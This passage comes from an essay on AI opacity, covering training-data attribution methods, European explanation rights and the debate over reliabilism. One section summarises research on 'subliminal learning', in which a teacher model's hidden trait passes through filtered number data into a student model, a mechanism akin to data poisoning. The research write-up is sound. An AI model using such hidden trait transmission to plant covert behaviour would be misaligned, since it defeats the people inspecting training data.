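where f(all data) is the actual output and sᵢ is the rate at which the output changes as wᵢ changes. To find these rates, a program called REPLAY goes through the training run from the last update to the first. At each update it calculates how the final output depends on the state of training at that point, and how each example in the batch affected that state. Storing every state would take too much space, so REPLAY saves a few and, as *GUILD* (2026) describes, recreates the others by repeating the updates in between. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which introduced the program, reports exact results for models with billions of parameters and thousands of updates.

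To test their predictions, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the examples and retrained. For an image network, the correlation between the predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best older methods. For a fine-tuned version of Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97, and the older methods did no better than chance. The predictions became less accurate as they removed more data, because the formula assumes that the output changes linearly. Attributing a single output also takes three to five times as much computation as training the network.

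The method requires training to be smooth, meaning that a slight change in an example's weight has a proportionate effect. Perceptron training is not smooth. If (2, 0) comes first and its update is multiplied by a positive number s, the weights become (2s, 0). They still classify (1, 1) correctly, so they don't change again, and the score for (−1, 2) is −2s. Extending this line to s = 0 predicts a score of 0 without (2, 0). But when (2, 0) is removed, (1, 1) changes the weights, and the score jumps to 1.

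Engineers can often make neural network training smooth by adjusting its settings. They can also train for a few hundred updates first and treat the result as the starting point. But the method then gives no information about the data in those first updates, and Kwok and colleagues found that training is most sensitive at the very beginning.

Even with the complete log, errors grow over a long run. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) predicted the effect of leaving one example out of one update. Earlier methods assumed plain gradient descent, but engineers nearly always use AdamW, a variant that carries running averages of past gradients from one update to the next. Accounting for AdamW raised the correlation between predicted and actual effects from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84 for GPT-2, a small language model. For the larger Llama 3.2-1B, the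 correlation reached only 0.28 at the highest learning rate and 0.67 at the lowest. The remaining error came mostly from the straight-line assumption and increased with the learning rate and the number of updates after the omission.

The logistic map shows how badly a straight-line estimate can fail. At a starting value of 0.51, the population after ten generations changes about 1,022 times as fast as the starting value. For a change of 0.01 in the starting value, the straight-line estimate is a difference of about 10, but the actual difference is 0.465, and the population always stays between 0 and 1.

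Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, met this problem when they trained small language models from scratch, half on web text and half on arithmetic. In training, the models saw problems with a multiplication followed by an addition, and the test reversed the order. For a model with 86 million parameters, they tried to trace the test results back through all 30,518 updates. The calculated effects grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per update. Over the whole run, that compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵², which is beyond the range of 32-bit numbers, and 44.7% of the calculated results were unusable. Limiting the growth produced usable numbers, but their correlation with actual retraining was only about 0.2, statistically indistinguishable from chance.

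Short stretches of training worked much better. Lee and colleagues examined four windows of 100 updates at different stages of learning in a model with 152 million parameters, and found typical correlations between 0.86 and 0.99. In the smaller model, the correlation fell to −0.08 when a window was lengthened to 400 updates, though these updates also used smaller batches.

The rankings of individual blocks of text were specific to the training run. When the researchers changed the random choices, the batch size or the optimiser, the correlation between the old and new rankings was at most 0.09. But the kinds of data that were most influential were similar across runs. Worked examples and single arithmetic facts were more than twice as common among the most influential blocks, both helpful and harmful, as in the data as a whole.

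Lee and colleagues also removed whole kinds of data and continued training from a point where the model had just begun to solve the test problems. Without worked examples it solved none of the 200 problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of data at random. Without single facts it solved 126. The worked examples had the same format as the test problems, so removing them may have hurt the model partly because it got less practice with that format.

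These results support both sides of the dispute. With a complete training record, researchers can predict quite accurately what would have happened without certain data, at least over short stretches, which nobody could do without the record. But the prediction is a list of scores for one run. The scores show that a block of text helped but not how, and they do not carry over to the next run. Søgaard's definition requires an explanation that holds in general, and so far only the findings about kinds of data come close.

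### What open models make possible

Outsiders can study the training of some language models almost as closely as their makers can. Pythia's developers published the training data in the order it was used, along with 154 versions of each model saved during training. A related collection, PolyPythias, repeats the training of some of the models. Some runs change both the starting weights and the order of the data, and others change only one.

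Nishida and colleagues used 18 of these runs to study which data moved a model towards its final parameters. If θₜ stands for the parameters before update t and θ* for the final ones, the contribution of a batch is the reduction in squared distance:

contribution = ‖θ* − θₜ‖² − ‖θ* − θₜ₊₁‖²

For example, if an update reduces the distance from 10 to 9, its contribution is 100 − 81 = 19. An update that moves the parameters away from their final values has a negative contribution. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, hardly any sampled passages had a negative contribution in the first half of training, but 8 to 10% did near the end.

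Texts about literature pointed more strongly towards the final parameters early in training, and texts about science and technology did so later. This shift was broadly the same across model sizes, starting weights and data orders, so it is the kind of general fact about how these models develop that someone trying to reduce training-opacity is looking for.

A text can also move the parameters towards their final values without having much effect on what the model can do. The saved versions of the model are mostly 1,000 updates apart, and the researchers treated all the passages between two versions as if the model had processed them in the same state. They also assumed plain gradient descent. On a small model, the correlation between the approximate and exact contributions of individual passages was 0.95 late in training but only about 0.6 early on. The published record is therefore least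 informative near the beginning of training, unless someone repeats the updates.

### Traits that readers cannot find in the data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a case, which they called subliminal learning, where reading the training data would not help explain what a model learned from it. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything but numbers and used the rest to fine-tune a second model, the student. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named cats more often than it had before fine-tuning.

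Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a way of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a grid of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, the addition might be two narrow grids with 64,000 weights in total instead of 16 million. The width of the narrow grids is called the rank. In the open models they tested, the trait passed to the student only at certain ranks, and it did not pass when they trained all the weights.

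The result also depended on whether the student was given the same standard opening instruction as during training. Before fine-tuning, one student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers at the best rank with the instruction, but only 12.9% without it.

Cloud and colleagues produced the most reliable cases with OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI does not publish its fine-tuning method, so Nief and colleagues could not examine those cases. Their evidence is therefore too narrow to fully support their title, since it covers a few open models and mostly one kind of trait.

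The numbers contain only a statistical trace of the trait. Schrodi and colleagues found that the effect depends on the few places where a teacher with the trait would choose a different number than a teacher without it. When they left those places out of training, the effect vanished. Someone who has both models can find these places, but not by just reading the lists of numbers.

A complete training history of the student would contain the numbers, their order and every update, but not the instruction that made the teacher love cats. Someone replaying the run could watch the student's preference develop without learning where it came from. Even knowing the instruction would not explain why learning to predict certain numbers makes the student favour cats. Nief and colleagues traced much of the effect to early layers of the student, at the words that training and testing had in common, but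 they do not know why the training changes these layers in that way.

### How much a summary of training has to cover

Nobody can read a full training history, so an explanation has to summarise it. For a network with n parameters trained on m batches, Søgaard counts at least m × n² interactions, because in each update any parameter can affect the change in any other. With a million parameters and a million batches, this comes to 10¹⁸. The network itself has only a million parameters to summarise, so he considers training-opacity much harder to reduce than inference-opacity.

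Søgaard also describes this count as the number of updates to the parameters, but there are only m × n updates, or 10¹² in the example. The larger figure is the number of possible influences of one parameter on another. A complete record of training can be shorter than either number implies, because the starting weights, the data, their order and the training program are enough to recreate everything else. This is why REPLAY needs to save only a few states. Like a printout of the weights, though, such a record is not an explanation.

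Søgaard suggests leaving out the individual steps and learning to predict the final parameters from a small number d of facts about the data, such as how many examples belong to each class. This requires about d × n numbers. With 50 facts and a million parameters, that would be 50 million numbers, far fewer than 10¹⁸ but still too many for a person to take in. The facts would also have to include the starting weights and the order of the data, because the same data can produce different networks when these vary.

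A still shorter summary would predict only properties of the network, such as its accuracy, from properties of the data. Søgaard warns that this may lose a great deal of information. One such summary is the finding that a model learned no arithmetic of the tested kind without worked examples. It helps engineers choose their data, but it does not explain the value of any particular weight.

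## Why debates about trustworthy AI run the two together

Whether a person should trust a network may depend on why it gave a certain output, on how training shaped it, or on neither. Many authors don't say which they mean. Some also treat a person's lack of knowledge as a fixed property of the system.

### Ignorance as a property of the system

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, calls the opacity of large networks "a structural and enduring property". Tran gives a good reason for this, which is that even someone with all the weights may be unable to tell what led to an output. But Tran also counts political and commercial incentives among the causes. Companies, for example, withhold weights and training data to protect their lead, and that part of the opacity would end if they published the material. Tran recommends relying less on explanations and more on audits and certificates,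 which makes sense where nobody can explain a model. But a regulator who accepts the opacity as permanent will not ask companies for the material they are withholding.

Nathan Wood and Andrew Rebera are more careful in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, since they separate opacity in practice from opacity in principle. But their examples of opacity in principle include systems whose underlying mathematics people do not know "(yet)", which further research could change.

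Policy texts contain similar wording. The preamble to the Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 regulation that amended the European Union's main AI law, the AI Act, lists "a lack of transparency of the AI system" among the risks "inherent to AI systems". *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer group BEUC, attributes people's not knowing why a company decided against them to "obscure algorithms". But the algorithm may be simple, as at the bank that approved Ana's loan, and the company may just not have disclosed it.

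Müller avoids this mistake by defining opacity as a relation between a person and a system, and complains that most discussions neglect to whom a system is opaque and to what extent. The opposite mistake is to assume that if a person doesn't know something, someone must be hiding it, and people who make it expect too much from publication.

### Two questions in one

Müller is careful about who finds a system opaque, but less careful about which question that person can't answer. He writes that a programmer "does not really know how these patterns came about", which is a statement about training. He supports it with a researcher's remark from a 2017 magazine article, "We can build these models, but we don't know how they work", which is about the trained network.

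Wood and Rebera combine the two kinds of opacity when they write that nearly all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in "their training process and functionality". One reason they give is that perhaps nobody knows which parts of a program people wrote and which it learned from data. That concerns the program's origins, and people can explain a network's outputs without knowing them.

Common definitions make it easy to confuse the two kinds of opacity. Read strictly, Burrell's phrase about not knowing "how or why" a classification resulted from the inputs concerns only the running of the system, but readers can easily take "how" to include how the system acquired its rule. Beisbart and Räz, whom Doboszewski and Elder quote, also cover training and use in a single sentence about what people cannot follow. Their sentence does no harm, because it is true of both.

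The phrase "black box" is even less specific, because it describes only the input and output that an outsider sees. Doboszewski and Elder apply it to the secret COMPAS program and to networks too complex to follow. They also mention scientists who deliberately treat a model as a black box because its details do not matter for their purpose. An Austrian court gave the phrase another meaning in the questions that led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a ruling on credit scoring by the Court of Justice of the European Union. There the "black box" is a confidential procedure in which only a court or authority sees protected information.

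Large networks usually have both inference-opacity and training-opacity, so an author writing about language models can switch between them without saying anything false. The switch becomes a problem once someone proposes a remedy.

### A diagnostic network

Suppose a hospital uses a deep network to estimate the probability of lung cancer from chest X-rays. The developer trained it on 200,000 images, of which 10,000 came from portable machines that staff wheel to patients too ill to move. Cancer appears in 40% of the portable images and 5% of the others. Portable machines also leave a faint grain in the image. The network gives one patient a probability of 0.82, and the doctor recommends a biopsy.

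| Person | Question | What stands in the way | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Why did I get 0.82, and what would have changed it? | Inference-opacity, and secrecy if the hospital knows more than it tells | A short, faithful account of what in the image mattered |
| Doctor | Should I rely on this result for this patient? | Missing test results, and inference-opacity if the case is unusual | Error rates for similar patients and machines, and a list of known faults |
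| Developer | Why did the network come to react to the grain? | Training-opacity | The training history, and new training runs with different data |
| Regulator | Does the system work well enough for every group, and does it still do so after updates? | Mostly secrecy | Test results by group, records of data and versions, and permission to run tests |

The developer could answer the patient by removing the grain from the image and running the network again, which requires no knowledge of how the network was trained. If the probability falls to 0.41, the patient learns that the grain had raised it, and the doctor can order a new X-ray once the machine is repaired.

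The developer still has to find out why the network reacts to grain. The percentages suggest an answer but do not prove it. To test it, the developer can train new networks on data in which cancer is equally common for both kinds of machine. If the reaction disappears in several runs with different starting weights, the imbalance was probably the cause. A single run would be weak evidence, because networks differ from run to run anyway.

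If the hospital instead published all the weights, the patient could recompute the 0.82 exactly and still not know the reason for it. The 200,000 images would not explain it either. They show that portable machines and cancer often went together, but not whether the network uses this. They also do not explain how the network got its parameters, since the same images could have produced a different network from other starting weights or in another order. Publishing the images would also carry a risk since, as Müller points out, nobody can rule out future methods of identifying the people in a dataset.

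Publishing the weights does help people who can experiment. An independent laboratory could use them to find the effect of the grain without outside help, but the patient needs the laboratory's finding.

### What European law requires in late 2026

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them.

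The Austrian case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract for €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-scoring company, had rated her creditworthiness as too low. It told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally, and cited trade secrecy for not saying more. The information it did give her suggested that her credit was very good. An expert for the Vienna court thought she should receive, among other things, the mathematical formula and the value the company had assigned to her for each factor.

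The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The ruling fits Beisbart's story of Susan, who knew every step of a computation but did not understand it. The judges also held that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining. They suggested that a company could, for example, tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

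That suggestion is workable even for a large network, because testing one particular change takes a single run, although finding the smallest change that reverses a decision is NP-complete for multilayer networks. But a few such tests do not explain in general why the network gives its outputs, so a company can comply with the ruling while its network remains inference-opaque.

The Vienna court had asked separately how the parameters influenced the score and where they came from. The CJEU's answer covers how the company used the customer's data to reach a result, but contains no express duty to explain how the parameters came about. The ruling therefore addresses why the system produced a given output and leaves training aside. The judges also decided that a company claiming a trade secret must show the material to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. A country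 may not adopt a general rule that excludes access.

The lung patient may not have this right, because the GDPR rule covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" and a doctor recommended the biopsy. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that in an earlier case, SCHUFA, the same court counted a credit score as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. A patient could argue that a doctor who nearly always follows the network also draws strongly on its output. But SCHUFA was about contracts, and it is unclear whether the reasoning extends to diagnoses.

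Article 86 of the AI Act contains its own right to an explanation. According to RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, it covers significant decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, so it can apply even if a person makes the final decision. The organisation must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A bank might answer that it refused an applicant because of a low score combined with a short employment history. This explains the decision, but not necessarily why the network gave the low score.

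Article 86 applies only to systems in Annex III of the Act, a list of sensitive uses such as credit scoring and hiring. The European Union regulates medical devices under Annex I, so the patient would normally have no right under Article 86 either.

The right in Article 86 formally applies already. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and although the Digital Omnibus postponed the first three sections of Chapter III, Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as the European Commission's *Article 86* shows. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Those rules take effect for Annex III only on 2 December 2027, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use the right before then. Systems already on the market by that date are also largely exempt until someone significantly changes their design.

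Article 53 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2025 as the date from which the chapter on these models applies, with enforcement a year later. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The summary covers the training content but not how training turned it into weights. For the small film recommender, it would mention the two films but not their order, which decided the weights.

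| Rule | Date of application | What it helps to answer | Use in the lung case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR right to meaningful information | May 2018 | Why the system gave this result | Doubtful, because a doctor decides |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Formally 2 August 2026, but the Annex III classification rules follow on 2 December 2027 | What part the system played in a decision | Normally none |
| AI Act, summary of training content | 2 August 2025 for new models, 2 August 2027 for older ones | What data went into training | Only if the developer built on a general-purpose model |
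| AI Act, duties for high-risk systems under Annex I | 2 August 2028 | Whether the developer has managed risks and documented the system | Helps mainly the regulator and the hospital |

The last row may still change for medical devices. By August 2027 the European Commission has to specify where other product laws protect people equally well, and it may limit the AI Act's duties there.

None of these rules requires anyone to explain how the training data led to the parameters. Researchers can say so little about this for large networks that nobody could fulfil a general duty to explain it. Lawmakers could more realistically require developers to keep the training history, so that investigators can examine it after a fault.

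### Whether trust needs an explanation at all

Durán and his co-authors argue that people can be justified in trusting an algorithm they cannot explain, much as most people who trust a thermometer could not explain how it works. They call this view computational reliabilism. In Durán and Jongsma's version, which Doboszewski and Elder quote, researchers are justified in believing an AI system's results if the algorithm is a reliable process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Durán and Formanek earlier named several kinds of evidence for reliability, including tests against known results, a record of past successes and failures, and expert judgement. None of this requires an explanation of an output or of the training. If they are right, the doctor may rely on the lung network despite both kinds of opacity.

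The philosopher David Watson asked in 2022 how anyone can be certain of a model's predictions without knowing the reasons behind them. Reliabilists can answer that a doctor using the model doesn't need to be certain. Doctors also prescribe drugs whose workings nobody fully understands.

A harder problem for reliabilists is that a system can be reliable in general but not in the case at hand. Suppose the hospital tests the network on 10,000 new X-rays, and it is right about 97% of the 9,000 from fixed machines and 70% of the 1,000 from portable ones. That is 9,430 correct results, or 94.3%, but for a patient with a portable X-ray, the relevant figure is 70%. Reliabilists can rightly reply that the hospital should have tested the two groups separately, but there are countless ways to divide patients into groups. Someone who knows that the network reacts to grain also knows which division to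 test, so understanding the network is a way to find out where it is reliable.

Doboszewski and Elder defend a narrower version of reliabilism. They studied the Event Horizon Telescope, a group of radio telescopes around the world that together produce images of black holes. The telescopes collect so little of the signal that very different images would fit the data, and algorithms have to fill the gaps. Doboszewski and Elder would trust an opaque network to fill them only where other methods independently check its results. Where such checks exist, they see little need to make the network explainable.

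In the hospital, a biopsy is an independent check, but doctors seldom order one for a patient whose result looks harmless. As a result, they find out about false alarms quickly and about missed cancers late or never.

Doboszewski and Elder also find that astronomers could train networks on simulations of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, but do not fully understand why these simulations succeed or fail. Doboszewski and Elder worry about this more than about the opacity of the networks themselves. So the source of the training data can matter for reliability even if nobody needs to know how the data shaped each parameter.

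Tran compares AI with medicines. Regulators required trials, approved drugs in phases and watched for harm after release, without waiting for a full causal account of each drug. The comparison supports the reliabilists up to a point, but a drug normally keeps the same composition after approval, whereas developers may retrain a network within weeks. Wood and Rebera note that a new version can replace a system before anyone has finished reviewing the old one. Evidence about the old version does not automatically apply to the new one, so the regulator would have to require new tests.

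Wood and Rebera trust the judgement of the people who use opaque systems. In their example, a security system flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a guard looks at the video, sees no weapon and prevents a tragedy. The guard doesn't need to understand the system because the evidence is visible. A radiologist can check a visible tumour in the same way, but not a pattern that only the network can detect. Wood and Rebera also acknowledge that people who supervise machines tend to defer to them.

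People want more from an explanation than evidence that a system is reliable. Müller argues that someone who asks why a bank rejected their application wants reasons that justify the decision, not only its cause. If a credit-scoring company could show that its scores were right 95% of the time, the Austrian customer would still not know whether it had used the right data about her and treated her fairly. The CJEU said the right to an explanation exists so that people can find this out, since they cannot properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

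Durán and his co-authors can accept this, because their claim is about when researchers may believe a result. They give the doctor a good answer to whether the probability of 0.82 is likely to be right, but they don't answer the patient's question about what led to that number.

### Doctors as black boxes

Søgaard asks what people compare networks with when they call them opaque, since the alternative is often a person. He returns to Mary, the doctor whose earlier patients with sleep apnoea all had bushy eyebrows. Her new patient, Eric, happens to notice her looking at his eyebrows and complains to the National Board of Health. He has no other evidence, and asking Mary may not help the board, because people are often wrong about what influenced them.

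The board could print out every step a network took to reach a diagnosis. If the training history was saved, the board could also look up which patients the network learned from and in what order. No such record exists of Mary's career, and she may have forgotten the patients herself. Søgaard concludes that networks are less opaque than people in practice, though he allows that people may be preferable for other reasons, such as their legal status or the dignity of the patient.

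Søgaard's comparison is right about access, but a network can be as opaque as Mary even when every number in it is visible. Søgaard says that a perfect brain scan would not make her transparent, because an explanation in terms of billions of neurons is of no use to anyone. An explanation in terms of billions of weights is equally useless.

Access is useful mainly because it allows experiments. The board could edit the eyebrows out of Eric's photograph, run the network again with everything else unchanged, and repeat this for a thousand other patients. The board cannot rerun Mary's diagnosis this way, because it cannot return her to the state she was in before she saw Eric. It could send doctors pairs of invented cases that differ only in the eyebrows, but this would reveal more about doctors in general than about Mary's diagnosis of Eric.

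However, the board can question Mary. She might answer that Eric's breathing stopped or became shallow 22 times an hour during a sleep test, and that doctors diagnose moderate sleep apnoea from 15 times an hour. Anyone can check this, and it justifies the diagnosis even if the eyebrows first made her suspect the condition. It is a justification in Müller's sense, but it may not faithfully explain how she reached her conclusion.

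Chatbots can now answer such questions too, and a doctor can check their reasons against the same sleep test. But their answers may be as unfaithful as Mary's to the process that produced the diagnosis. Questioning Mary or a chatbot therefore helps people judge a diagnosis, but it does not remove inference-opacity.

Responsibility is a clearer difference. Wood and Rebera hold that people, unlike machines, can bear moral responsibility. If Mary was careless, the board can reprimand her or stop her from practising, and knowing this gives her a reason to take care. Withdrawing a network protects patients but does not hold the network to account.

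The hospital and the developer can still be responsible for what the network does. Müller points out that criminal law judges people partly by what they believed and what they should have known. By that standard, the developer of the lung network could be at fault for never comparing portable and fixed machines, although nobody could have fully explained the network. Müller also holds that people cannot be responsible for what they cannot know. Opacity would then excuse the developer only for faults that reasonable testing would have missed.
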